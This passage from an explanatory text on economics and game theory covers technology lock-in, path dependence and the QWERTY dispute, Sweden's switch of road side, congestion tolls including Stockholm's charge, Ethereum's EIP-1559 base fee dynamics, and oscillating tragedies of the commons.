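While the market is open, d goes up or down by 1 with equal probability at each purchase. This is a random walk, and it ends at +10 or −10. Let p(d) be the chance that A wins from a lead of d. After the next purchase the lead is d + 1 or d − 1, so p(d) must be the average of p(d + 1) and p(d − 1). The values therefore lie on a straight line. Since p is 0 at −10 and 1 at +10:

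chance that A wins = (d + 10)/20

From an even start, the walk takes 100 purchases on average to end. From d = −8, it takes 36.

If a designer who wants A to win recruits two extra A-buyers, d rises by 2 and A's chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points, whether the market is level or A is eight behind. A permanent subsidy of 2 for A-buyers raises A's chance by the same amount, because it moves both thresholds down by 2.

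A campaign that changes the preferences of later buyers is worth more if it starts early. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* extends the analysis to unequal numbers of R- and S-buyers. The last column of the table assumes that a campaign raises the share of later buyers who prefer A from 50 to 55 per cent.

| State of the market | A's chance without help | With two extra A-buyers | With the campaign |
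|---|---|---|---|
| Level, d = 0 | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| A eight behind, d = −8 | 10% | 20% | 34% |
| 100 purchases after B has won, d = −110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Immediately after B reached its winning lead, recruiting two A-buyers could still reopen the market. But B's lead then grows by one with every purchase, and so does the number of recruits needed. After 100 more purchases, the designer would need 101 recruits to bring the lead back to −9, where A would have only a 5 per cent chance of winning.

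Waiting is therefore harmful mainly because the market may close in the meantime. From an even start, the probability that the market is still open is 68 per cent after 50 purchases, 37 per cent after 100, and 11 per cent after 200.

Arthur also considers identical buyers, a case that shows how much the cost of a subsidy can rise. Suppose a buyer who chooses A gets 10 plus the number of past A-buyers, while one who chooses B gets 8 plus twice the number of past B-buyers. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 100 purchases the next buyer gets 110, but would have got 208 if everyone before had chosen B. At the start, a total subsidy of just over 2 would have been enough to lead every buyer to choose B. After 100 purchases, switching buyers to B takes more than 2,650, because the designer has to compensate about 50 buyers in a row before B can compete without a subsidy.

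### Urns and the meaning of path dependence

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a simpler example of the same kind of feedback. It starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of maroon balls settles down, but every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

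The urn never reaches a point of no return, yet early events matter most. One extra maroon ball at the start raises the expected final share of maroon from one half to two thirds. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, an extra ball raises it only to 50.5 per cent. In Arthur's market, an extra recruit has the same effect at any time before lock-in, whereas the effect of adding a ball to the urn shrinks with every draw. A designer who knows that early action matters therefore still needs to know which kind of process is involved.

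*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) uses variations on the urn to separate increasing returns and path dependence, which many writers treat as the same thing. In one variation, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Earlier draws affect the chances at each later draw but not the long-run mix, which always approaches an even split.

Another of Page's urns has increasing returns for both colours but only one possible outcome. Drawing maroon adds one maroon and one brown ball, which raises the chance of maroon because there are always fewer maroon balls than brown. Drawing brown adds a batch of brown balls, and the batches grow over time, so brown eventually takes over completely. In a third urn, with four colours, drawing red adds maroon and drawing maroon adds red, while green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing a colour makes it less likely to be drawn next time, so there are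 no increasing returns, but red and maroon together can still end up with any share of the urn.

Page also reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which the order of past events matters. When only the number of each kind of event matters, he calls it "phat dependence". The Pólya urn is phat dependent, since three maroon draws and one brown draw have the same effect in any order. Arthur's market is path dependent, as the example of the 20 buyers showed.

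Around 1900, petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns. Arthur suggests that petrol won because one or two petrol models were temporarily ahead between 1896 and 1898, and that a fully developed steam car might have been better. Page thinks petrol would have won almost every time, because its returns grew much faster. Most Americans lived in rural areas, and a farmer could carry petrol home in a can. If Page is right, an early push for steam would have been wasted. We can't rerun history to find out which of them is right, and evidence of increasing returns isn't enough to settle it.

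### Acting before the facts are known

Designers can most easily influence a competition between technologies when they know least about which one to favor. In a 1987 essay on standards, the economic historian Paul David described the period in which a public authority can easily influence such a competition as a narrow policy window. He compared the authority to a blind giant, because it is most powerful when it knows least about what to do. He added that whatever it chooses will leave behind angry "orphans", users whose technology loses support.

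David Collingridge described a broader version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much else has adapted to the technology that change is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission on the motor car worried most about dust from untarred roads. The same dilemma troubles people who fear that AI could lock in particular values or institutions.

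As a rough illustration, suppose a designer in Arthur's market can recruit two buyers and has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better technology at the start, a 90 per cent chance after 100 purchases, and certainty after 200. While the market is still open, recruiting the two buyers to the better technology raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and recruiting them to the worse one lowers that chance by 10.

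| When the designer acts | Chance that the market is still open | Chance that the designer picks correctly | Average gain for the better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 60% | 2.0 points |
| After 100 purchases | 37% | 90% | 2.9 points |
| After 200 purchases | 11% | 100% | 1.1 points |

With these numbers, it is best to wait a while but not until the answer is certain. If the designer were 70 per cent sure at the start, acting immediately would be better, with an average gain of 4 points. So the case for acting early depends on both how quickly people learn and how quickly the market closes.

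Sometimes an organisation with quite different aims settles the choice of technology before anyone considers the wider consequences. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this happened with reactors cooled by ordinary water. The US Navy adopted them for submarines and developed them heavily, so they had a long head start when a market for civilian nuclear power appeared. By the time other designs were ready, water-cooled reactors were entrenched. Cowan writes that people consider the design inferior to its rivals, but nobody knows how good the rivals would have become if they had been developed as much.

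### Keeping the choice open

A designer who doesn't yet know which technology is better can try to keep both available. David suggested this in his 1987 essay, even if it meant losing some immediate efficiency. Collingridge likewise recommended choosing technologies that people can later correct or abandon cheaply.

One method is to support whichever technology is behind. In the example, suppose the designer recruits one buyer for the trailing technology whenever the lead reaches 9. The lead falls back to 8, and the market never locks in. In the long run, the designer must recruit one buyer for every 17 ordinary buyers. The larger problem is that users remain divided. After 1,000 purchases, an R-buyer gets about 520 from A if the market is evenly split, but 1,020 if everyone has chosen A. Even S-buyers would be much better off if everyone chose A than if the market were evenly split.

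Arthur warns that if governments subsidise road or rail whenever one falls behind, a small subsidy may do nothing, while a large one may drive out the former leader. He also considers giving the pioneers of a promising technology a right to compensation from later users. But if the right covers only one exact design, latecomers can avoid it with a small change, and if it covers the whole technology, it discourages others from exploring it.

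Another method is to make the technologies compatible. Suppose each A-buyer benefits B-users half as much as another B-buyer would, and vice versa. A given lead then matters half as much, so the thresholds move from 10 to 20. The walk ends after an average of 400 purchases instead of 100, and users get more from whichever technology they choose. With full compatibility, there is no threshold.

Incompatible systems can sometimes be linked. Railways with different gauges, for example, can run trains with adjustable axles or lay a third rail. In the 1890s, rotary converters allowed power companies to supply existing direct-current districts from alternating-current stations. Such links cost money to build and maintain, and they can limit both systems to their shared features. They can also help a poor technology survive by giving its users less reason to switch.

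The designer might also delay adoption, for example with a temporary ban or required trials, though buyers then have to keep their old equipment longer. Delay helps only if people learn something in the meantime. In Arthur's model a technology improves mainly through use, so a ban on all use also stops much of the learning. People would learn more from small trials of both technologies, provided the results come in before buyers elsewhere give one technology a decisive lead.

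### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. By Arthur's account, the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the type bars of his machine from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, so typists learned the layout, which gave employers more reason to buy the machines. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout survived long after jamming had ceased to matter, although August Dvorak had designed a better one in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that faster typing on the Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Arthur had repeated a claim that the Dvorak layout was 35 per cent faster.

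Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy researchers had measured the progress of the Dvorak and QWERTY groups differently, in a way that favoured Dvorak. Dvorak, who held the patent on the layout, was a naval officer at the time and may have run the tests. In a 1956 study for the US government, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on the Dvorak keyboard. They needed about 100 hours of practice to regain their old speed, and QWERTY typists who then trained alongside them improved more. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias. Liebowitz and Margolis also reviewed ergonomic studies, most of which found that Dvorak had an advantage of only a few per cent.

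They also argued that if a better technology exists, someone can profit from getting people to adopt it. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey later asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not changed keyboards. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this reasoning circular because it assumes that markets correct their own failures. The most profitable choice for one company today, given what everyone else has learned, may differ from what would have been best for society. He also argued that once researchers have found positive feedback in a market, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the best technology won, so those who claim it did should have to prove it.

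McCloskey's question still helps in judging how large Dvorak's advantage could be. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and a typist types for 20 hours a week. If Dvorak were 35 per cent faster, it would save about five hours a week, and the company would recover the time in about five months. Large employers would probably have noticed. If Dvorak were 5 per cent faster, it would save just under an hour a week, and recovering the time would take about two years, by which point many typists would have left. Companies' refusal to switch is therefore evidence against a large advantage, but only weak evidence against a small one. Dvorak may be slightly better, but no reliable study has shown a gain large enough to make QWERTY a costly mistake.

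That conclusion weakens the most famous example of a market locked into a bad technology, but not the case for path dependence. David points out that even when a system has several equally efficient equilibria, history may be needed to explain which one it reached. Arthur gives the example of clock hands, which tell the time equally well in either direction. Some early clocks, including one made in 1433 for Florence cathedral, ran anticlockwise, but that convention disappeared after about 1550.

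### How Sweden changed sides of the road

Arthur introduced his model with the example of drivers choosing a side of the road. He noted that once everyone has settled on one side, small inducements to individual drivers would probably fail, so a government that wants a change must find another method. Sweden had already found one when it switched the whole country from driving on the left to the right at five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967.

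The benefits to Sweden of switching to driving on the right had been growing for years. Its neighbours already drove on the right, and cross-border traffic was increasing. Most Swedish cars also had their steering wheels on the left, which made it hard to see past the vehicle ahead when overtaking on a narrow road. Even so, about 83 per cent of voters rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. Parliament approved it in 1963, when the number of cars was rising quickly and further delay would have meant converting more roads and vehicles.

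On a real road, a gradual change would kill people, so the Swedish government switched sides almost all at once. It banned most traffic during the night, and at ten minutes to five it ordered the remaining vehicles to stop, move to the other side and wait until five. Workers had prepared junctions and hundreds of thousands of road signs, and a long publicity campaign had made sure drivers knew the date and knew that other drivers knew it too.

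Sweden's switch to driving on the right needed a single authority over all the roads, and everyone had to be able to switch at the same moment. It also depended on most cars already being suited to driving on the right, although many buses needed new doors or replacement. Drivers had to learn new habits, but these took far less practice than a new keyboard layout. Accidents fell at first, apparently because people drove more carefully, and later returned to their earlier level.

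## Road tolls and transaction fees

A road becomes less attractive as more people drive on it, unlike a convention such as keeping to the right, which becomes more attractive as more people follow it. Because of this negative feedback, a congested road network usually has only one stable traffic pattern, which may be a poor one. As with the cost of injury in hawk-dove, a price can move the equilibrium, but only while the price is charged.

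### A toll on the bridge

Suppose commuters can reach a city by a ring road, which always takes 1 hour, or over a bridge, which takes x hours when a share x of them use it. The bridge is faster as long as anyone still uses the ring road, so everyone ends up on the bridge and the trip takes 1 hour, just as it would without the bridge.

The average travel time is (1 − x) + x × x, or 1 − x + x² hours. This is lowest at x = ½, when half the commuters take 1 hour, half take 30 minutes, and the average is ¾ of an hour. Without a toll, this even split would not last, since anyone on the ring road could save half an hour by switching to the bridge. People who switch ignore the delay they cause to others. If another 1 per cent of commuters move to the bridge, everyone already there loses 0.01 hours, so each newcomer adds a total of x hours to the others' travel time.

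Suppose the city charges bridge users a toll worth x hours of their time. The crossing time and toll together come to 2x hours, against 1 hour for the ring road, so the bridge's advantage is 1 − 2x. The hawk's advantage in hawk-dove was also 1 − 2x, and the commuters likewise move to an even split, whether more or fewer than half of them start on the bridge.

At the even split, bridge users drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while the others drive for an hour. Time and toll together still come to an hour for everyone, so commuters gain only when the city uses the revenue, which is worth a quarter of an hour per commuter. If the city returns the money in equal shares, everyone's total falls to three quarters of an hour.

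### Potential games

In many games, self-interested moves can repeat in a cycle, because one player's gain gives another a reason to move. This can't happen on congested roads if people move one at a time. Suppose there are ten commuters, the ring road takes 60 minutes, and the bridge takes 6 minutes for each person on it. We can score any arrangement by imagining the users of each road joining it one by one, adding up the travel times they would find on joining, and making the sum negative. With four people on the bridge, the score is −(6 × 60 + 6 + 12 + 18 + 24) = −420. If a fifth person moves to the bridge, their trip falls from 60 minutes to 30, and the score rises by the same 30, to −390.

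The two numbers always match, because someone who switches roads removes the last term from one road's sum and adds the next term to the other's, and the difference between those terms is the change in their own travel time. A potential is a function that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whoever moves, and a game that has one is a potential game. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* cites an early use of a potential in a 1956 traffic model by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten. In 1973, Robert Rosenthal used one to prove that congestion games with finitely many players have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition of potential games in 1996.

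Ten people can divide themselves between two roads in only 1,024 ways. If each person switches roads only to save time, every switch raises the potential, so no arrangement ever repeats. The switching must therefore end, and it can end only when nobody would save time by switching, which is a Nash equilibrium.

In a large population, the potential rises as long as people tend to move towards options with higher payoffs. Its negative is therefore a Lyapunov function for every adjustment rule of this kind. For the ring road and the bridge, the potential is −(1 − x + x²/2), which is highest when everyone uses the bridge. With the toll it becomes −(1 − x + x²), which is minus the average travel time, so commuters who pursue their own interest also shorten the average trip.

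### Tolls for a planner who lacks information

A real planner doesn't know how much each trip is worth to the person making it and can't check which route everyone takes. Asking drivers what their trips are worth and then assigning routes would not work, because a driver assigned the long route could take the short one instead. No toll can make one route the best choice regardless of what others do, because drivers with the same preferences would then all take it.

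Sandholm's solution, published in 2002, is to set a toll on each street equal to the number of drivers on it times the delay that one more driver would add for each of them. If u drivers use a street and the trip along it takes c(u), the toll is u × c′(u), which gives the toll of x on the bridge. The planner only needs to know how many cars are on each street and how traffic affects speed there.

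The toll also adjusts to demand that the planner cannot see. Suppose the bridge is the only road, and people stay at home if the trip is not worth the travel time and toll. It is efficient for one third of them to drive if the values they put on the trip range evenly from 0 to 1 hour, and for half to drive if the values range evenly from 0 to 2 hours. A toll equal to current use, u, produces the right number in both cases, because people stop joining when the trip is worth 2u to the next driver, which is that driver's own travel time plus the delay to others.

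Sandholm proves that under these tolls, the efficient pattern is the only equilibrium and traffic converges to it from every starting point. He calls this evolutionary implementation, because people reach the equilibrium by adjusting their behaviour over time, without having to work it out in advance. The proof covers any dynamic in which more successful strategies tend to become more common, people keep adjusting until they reach an equilibrium, and small changes in traffic never make people's responses jump.

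The result also assumes that the population is large enough that no individual noticeably affects traffic, that everyone trades time against money at the same rate, and that nobody can choose to travel at a different hour. Delays must increase with traffic, and must not level off so quickly that the sum of delay and toll stops rising. If they do level off that quickly, the efficient pattern is still locally stable, but traffic might settle into a different pattern. A road with a constant travel time, like the ring road, causes little difficulty.

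The replicator dynamic fails one of these conditions. If everyone is on the bridge when the toll begins, commuters who only imitate each other all stay there and pay until a few try the ring road. An all-dove population stays all-dove in the same way.

Once traffic has settled, the planner can fix the tolls at their current levels. The efficient pattern remains globally stable, because congestion still pushes drivers away from crowded streets. With a fixed toll of ½, for example, the bridge costs x + ½ and the ring road costs 1, so commuters still divide evenly. But a fixed toll stops being right if conditions change. If an improvement cuts the ring road trip to 0.8 hours, the best share on the bridge is 40 per cent. The variable toll produces that share, but the fixed toll puts only 30 per cent of drivers on the bridge.

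The planner can also use the revenue to pay drivers on less congested roads. In the example, a bridge toll of x/2 and a payment of ¼ to ring-road users again produce an even split. Everyone bears a cost of ¾, and no money is left over. This works if the number of commuters is fixed. Otherwise, the payment may attract people who would have done better to stay at home.

### Stockholm's charge, on and off

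For about 15 years before congestion charges began, traffic grew in the rest of the Stockholm region but stayed roughly stable into the centre, probably because the roads there were full. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that trips on the main roads took about three times as long as they would have on empty roads.

In January 2006, Stockholm began a seven-month trial of a congestion charge. Cameras and electronic tags recorded vehicles at 18 points around the inner city. Drivers paid the equivalent of 1 to 2 euros, depending on the time of day, each time they passed one of these points in either direction, up to 6 euros a day. There was no charge at night, on weekends or on holidays. An already congested bypass was also free, because the surrounding municipalities strongly opposed charging for it.

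The aim was to cut traffic across the cordon by 10 to 15 per cent. Traffic in charged hours fell further in the first weeks, then settled at about 22 per cent below its 2005 level. Time lost to congestion on the main roads fell by about a third in the morning peak and half in the afternoon peak. In a travel survey that Eliasson treats with caution, the largest group of vanished trips was journeys to work that had moved to public transport, and very few trips had moved to the bypass.

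When the trial ended on 31 July 2006, traffic rebounded immediately, though it remained 5 to 10 per cent below its 2005 level over the next year. Eliasson thinks some people had probably formed new habits, but roadworks and faulty equipment make the size of this effect uncertain. The charge returned in August 2007, and traffic fell again, to 18.7 per cent below the 2005 level in the rest of that year. Traffic fell both times the charge began and rose when it stopped, so the charge is a much more likely cause than any gradual trend.

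The effect lasted. In 2013, traffic was 22.1 per cent below its 2005 level, even though the population had grown and inflation had reduced the real value of the charge. The end of an exemption for alternative-fuel cars in 2012 accounts for some of the later decline. Drivers had also become somewhat more responsive to the charge by 2009, perhaps because people can change more of their habits over several years than in a few months.

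Stockholm's charge follows a timetable, whereas Sandholm's toll varies with current traffic. The city also based its target loosely on earlier proposals, so the results show that drivers respond to a price, but not that the price was the best one. According to *Long-term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (2018), the peak charge rose by 75 per cent in January 2016, and the system expanded to cover all car traffic between northern and southern Stockholm.

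Traffic came back when the charge stopped, so a lasting improvement required lasting political support. Before the trial, 39 per cent of newspaper articles about the charge were negative and only 3 per cent were positive. By the end, 42 per cent were positive, and in September 2006, 53 per cent of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009), in *The Stockholm congestion-charging trial 2006*, conclude that travel times improved enough for the public to notice, and that this was pivotal to the change in attitudes. Opponents had proposed the referendum expecting to win, and they might have won if it had taken place before the trial.

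### A price that changes every 12 seconds

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, also has to ration limited capacity, but it revises its price after every block of transactions, about 7,200 times a day. Many independent computers keep copies of its records and must process every transaction, so each block can hold only a limited amount of work, measured in units called gas. Users originally bid for space in the next block and paid whatever they bid, so they had to guess how much to offer.

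In 2021, Ethereum adopted a proposal by Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP-1559*, which introduced a base fee that everyone pays for each unit of gas. Blocks have a target of half their maximum size, and after each block the software applies this rule:

next base fee = base fee × (1 + ⅛ × (gas used − target) / target)

A full block uses twice the target, so the fee rises by 12.5 per cent. An empty block lowers it by 12.5 per cent, and a half-full block leaves it unchanged. If demand jumps and six blocks in a row are full, the fee doubles in 72 seconds. The spare half of each block absorbs some of the extra demand while the fee rises.

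Like Sandholm's toll, the base fee adjusts without anyone knowing what users are willing to pay. Sandholm's toll has a fixed value for each level of use, while the base fee keeps rising for as long as blocks are above the target. The base fee can therefore bring use to the target without a formula for the cost of congestion. But someone still has to choose the target, and the rule doesn't ensure that it is the best one.

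The producers who assemble blocks might try to lower the base fee by leaving blocks empty for long enough, so that users could pay them larger tips instead. Buterin and colleagues argue that this plan would be unstable, because any producer who broke the agreement and filled a block would collect the tips, and nobody could prove who had done it. A group would need more than half of the network's block-producing power to profit. Producers also gain nothing by raising the base fee, since the software destroys that money.

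### Overcorrection

A price that pushes use in the right direction can still miss the target if people respond too strongly. Suppose all commuters take whichever road was cheaper yesterday. If everyone used the bridge yesterday, it cost 2 in time and toll, so everyone takes the ring road today. The empty bridge then looks free, so they all return tomorrow. The trip takes 1 hour every day, so the toll achieves nothing. If only one commuter in ten reconsiders each day, the share on the bridge ends up between 45 and 55 per cent, and the average trip is within 10 seconds of the best possible.

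Gain is the strength of a response to an error. For the base fee, it depends on the step size of ⅛ and on how sharply users react. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in the fee reduces use by e per cent when the fee is close to the level that meets the target. Each block then multiplies a small error in the fee by 1 − e/8. As in the hawk-dove population that adjusts in rounds, the fee can overshoot and still settle, but if e is above 16, each overshoot is larger than the last.

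Users react this sharply if many of them have nearly the same maximum price. In the extreme case, there is enough demand to fill every block at any fee up to 100, and none above it. If the fee starts at 95, a full block raises it to 106.9. The next block is empty, which lowers the fee to 93.5, and another full block raises it to 105.2. The fee keeps moving above and below 100 even though demand stays the same.

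*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) found that the step size strongly affects whether the base fee settles or becomes chaotic. When the fee is chaotic, some pairs of starting fees follow paths that repeatedly come close together and separate again, although the rule is not random. Some learning rules behave similarly. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, note that long runs of alternating full and empty blocks have also occurred on the real network.

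Leonardos and colleagues prove that under steady demand, the average block stays between the target and about 6.3 per cent above it, even when the fee is chaotic. The upper limit comes from the extreme case, in which every block is either full or empty. The fee rises 12.5 per cent after a full block and falls 12.5 per cent after an empty one. One rise and one fall together leave it 1.6 per cent lower, so there must be slightly more full blocks than empty ones to keep the fee from falling indefinitely. The fee has no long-term trend when 53.1 per cent of blocks are full, and since a full block is twice the target, average use is then 6.3 per cent above the target.

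In practice, blocks were at first about 2.9 per cent larger than the target. The excess fell to about 2 per cent after a 2022 change to Ethereum that, among other things, made blocks arrive at regular intervals. If an empty block instead divided the fee by 1.125, increases and decreases would cancel out exactly. The analysis by Leonardos and colleagues suggests that average use would then equal the target, even if the fee never settled. A designer who cares only about the long-run load on the network can therefore tolerate some oscillation. But oscillation still affects users who need a transaction in the next block and computers that struggle with full blocks.

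### The cost of a late response

Delay makes overcorrection more likely, because the price keeps moving after it has changed enough. The table shows how sharply users can react to a base fee that is some blocks old before small errors in the fee start to grow.

| Delay in users' response | Largest e at which small errors die away |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| 1 block (12 seconds) | 8 |
| 5 blocks (1 minute) | 2.3 |
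| 10 blocks (2 minutes) | 1.2 |
| 50 blocks (10 minutes) | 0.25 |

A delay of one minute therefore reduces the limit by a factor of seven. A designer can compensate with a smaller step. In a developers' forum thread on *EIP-1559*, one participant argued that a divisor of 8 would cause oscillations, 30 would be tolerable, and 100 or more would be much better. But smaller steps slow the response to real changes in demand. The fee takes six full blocks to double with a divisor of 8, but would take 22 with a divisor of 30 and 70, or 14 minutes, with a divisor of 100.

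When users respond late to a fee, it can spike sharply before it settles. *From 60M to 200M*, a simulation study from September 2026, modelled a planned increase in Ethereum's maximum block size from 60 million to 200 million units of gas. The limit grew over about four hours, but new demand arrived at once, and users responded to a price averaged over roughly the previous 200 blocks. In the higher-demand scenarios, blocks filled up and the base fee rose steeply before users cut back. The spike was largest when users were least sensitive to price, because only a much higher fee reduced their demand. Fees had roughly stabilised in all 12 scenarios after ten hours.

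In nine of the scenarios, typical use then settled near the new target of 100 million. In the other three, blocks stayed below the target even after the base fee fell almost to zero. Users were paying mostly tips, so cutting the base fee further barely changed the total they paid. Lowering a price can't raise use to a target if demand would be too low even at a price of zero.

### What had changed by 2026

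The update formula was the same in 2026 as in 2021. Version 2.0.5 of Alloy, a software library for Ethereum, still used a divisor of 8 and a maximum block size of twice the target. But the maximum had risen from 30 million units of gas to 60 million, and the target from 15 million to 30 million.

An Ethereum upgrade called Glamsterdam will count the gas for running transactions separately from the gas for adding permanent data to Ethereum's records. According to Ethereum Improvement Proposals, only the larger of the two amounts will determine whether a block is full and how the base fee changes. For example, if a block uses 80 million units of gas for running transactions and 50 million for new data, the fee will respond only to the 80 million.

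By late November 2026, the upgrade was running on one test network. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that developers had set a date for a second test network but not for the main one. Some Ethereum programs depend on the old gas costs and could fail under the new ones. Coin Insider's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Faces 2027 Delay Over Smart Contract Compatibility* reported that the Ethereum Foundation had contacted more than 50 affected companies, and that developers did not expect to launch before mid-January 2027. The rules behind the fee become harder to change as more software depends on them, even though the fee itself can change every 12 seconds.

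## A shared resource that changes as it is used

A road recovers overnight from heavy traffic, so a toll only has to deal with current congestion. A fishery or a pasture may take years to recover, so people who use it today change what everyone can gain from it later. In a 1968 essay, the ecologist Garrett Hardin called the usual bad outcome the tragedy of the commons. Each herder gains by adding another animal, and together they ruin the pasture. But a ruined pasture also changes the herders' incentives. When little grass is left to take, restraint may become the better choice, and the grass may grow back.

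### Two coupled equations

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, added the state of the resource to the replicator dynamic. Let x be the share of cooperators, who use the resource sparingly and help it recover, and let n be the state of the resource, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Then:

ε × rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (payoff to cooperating − payoff to defecting)

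rate of change of n = n(1 − n) × (θx − (1 − x))

The first equation is the replicator dynamic, except that the payoffs now depend on n as well as x. When ε is small, people change their behaviour much faster than the resource changes. In the second equation, cooperators restore the resource at a rate θ and defectors degrade it at a rate 1, so the resource grows only if the share of cooperators exceeds 1/(1 + θ). The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1.

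Four numbers describe the payoff difference. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, interpret them as incentives to lead or follow a change in behaviour:

- L₀ is the gain from cooperating when the resource is empty and everyone else defects (leading a recovery).
- F₀ is the gain from cooperating when the resource is empty and everyone else cooperates (following a recovery).
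- L₁ is the gain from defecting when the resource is full and everyone else cooperates (leading a gold rush).
- F₁ is the gain from defecting when the resource is full and everyone else defects (following a gold rush).

Between these extremes, the advantage of cooperating is a weighted average:

(1 − n)(F₀x + L₀(1 − x)) − n(L₁x + F₁(1 − x))

Weitz and colleagues assume that L₁ and F₁ are positive, so a player always does better by defecting when the resource is full. The outcome then depends mostly on which strategy does better when the resource is empty.

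### Collapse, oscillation and recovery

Near the state with no resource and no cooperators, the share of cooperators changes at the rate L₀/ε while the resource shrinks at the rate 1. If L₀ is negative, both shrink, so collapse is an attractor.

The resource can also collapse while many people cooperate. If L₀ is positive but F₀ is negative, people on an empty resource cooperate when few others do and defect when most others cooperate. As in hawk-dove, behaviour settles at a mix, with a share L₀/(L₀ − F₀) of cooperators. The resource recovers only if this share exceeds 1/(1 + θ). In one example that Weitz and colleagues simulate, L₀ = 3, F₀ = −1 and θ = 0.2. Three quarters of the population cooperate, but recovery requires more than five sixths, so the resource stays empty.

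If L₀ and F₀ are both positive, the system goes round in a loop. Cooperation spreads on an empty resource, the resource fills up, defection spreads, and the resource empties again. To see whether the loop widens or narrows, consider its four corners. Paths approach each corner in one direction and leave it in another:

| Corner | Rate of approach | Rate of departure |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, all defect | 1 | L₀/ε |
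| Empty, all cooperate | F₀/ε | θ |
| Full, all cooperate | θ | L₁/ε |
| Full, all defect | F₁/ε | 1 |

The path gets closer to the corners with every lap if the product of the approach rates is larger than the product of the departure rates. Both ε and θ cancel, which leaves the condition for growing oscillations:

F₀ × F₁ > L₀ × L₁

Oscillations therefore grow when the product of the incentives to follow is larger than the product of the incentives to lead. If it is smaller, the system spirals in to a steady state where a share 1/(1 + θ) of the agents cooperate and the resource is partly full. If the two products are equal, the system repeats whatever cycle it started on.

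The next table gives one set of payoffs from Weitz and colleagues for each outcome. Each list gives what a player earns when both cooperate, when cooperating against a defector, when defecting against a cooperator, and when both defect.

| | Collapse | Oscillation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, empty resource | 6, 2, 4, 3 | 3.5, 1, 2, 0.75 | 3.5, 1, 2, 0.05 |
| Payoffs, full resource | 4, 1, 6, 2 | 4, 1, 4.5, 1.25 | 4, 1, 7, 2 |
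| L₀ and F₀ | −1 and 2 | 0.25 and 1.5 | 0.95 and 1.5 |
| L₁ and F₁ | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 3 and 1 |
| θ | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| F₀F₁ against L₀L₁ | L₀ is negative | 0.375 > 0.125 | 1.5 < 2.85 |
| Long-run state | empty, all defect | ever wider swings | one third cooperate, resource 40 per cent full |

In the collapse example, when the resource is empty, the game is a stag hunt, so nobody gains by being the first to cooperate. Even if nearly everyone cooperates at first, the population ends in collapse, because the resource fills up, which tempts people to defect, and their defection empties it.

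In the oscillation example with ε = 0.1, each low is roughly the cube of the one before, so a resource that falls to 1 per cent of its full level in one cycle falls to about a millionth of it in the next. The resource always recovers in the equations, but a real fish stock would probably be extinct.

A designer could stop these swings by changing a single payoff. If someone who cooperates alone on an empty resource earned a little over 0.5 more, L₀ would exceed 0.75 and the inequality would reverse. Raising θ, for example by helping cooperators replant faster, would not stop the swings, because θ does not appear in the condition.

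### Whether faster feedback helps

In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the speed of the resource affects how long each lap takes but not the outcome. Tilman and colleagues found that speed can decide whether the system cycles at all. The two models make different assumptions about what the resource does when behaviour stays the same. In the first, the resource keeps moving until it is completely empty or full, unless the share of cooperators is exactly 1/(1 + θ). In the second, fish breed and pollution decays, so the resource settles at a level that matches current use. For pollution that decays at a constant rate, suitable units give:

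rate of change of n = ε(x − n)

Here n = 0 is the level reached if everyone uses the resource heavily, and n = 1 is the level reached if everyone uses it lightly. The −n term makes any disturbance to the resource shrink by itself, faster when ε is larger. With the incentives L₀ = 1, F₀ = 3, L₁ = 2 and F₁ = 1, the model of Weitz and colleagues oscillates at every speed. In this model, with the same incentives, the population settles with 58 per cent using the resource lightly if ε is above about 0.065, and cycles if ε is lower.

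Tilman and colleagues also let different parts of the environment tip at different levels of cooperation. The speed matters unless every part tips at the same level, the limiting case that Weitz and colleagues studied.

Faster feedback makes a steady state more likely, but that state may be a poor one. In another example, L₁ is slightly negative, so nobody gains by starting a gold rush, and a full resource used lightly by everyone is always an attractor. With fast feedback, most starting points lead instead to a mix in which 41 per cent of agents use the resource lightly and the resource is 41 per cent full. When feedback slows, a cycle replaces that mix. When it slows further, the cycle disappears and every starting point leads to the full resource. A regulator who sped up the feedback here would enlarge the basin of the worse state.

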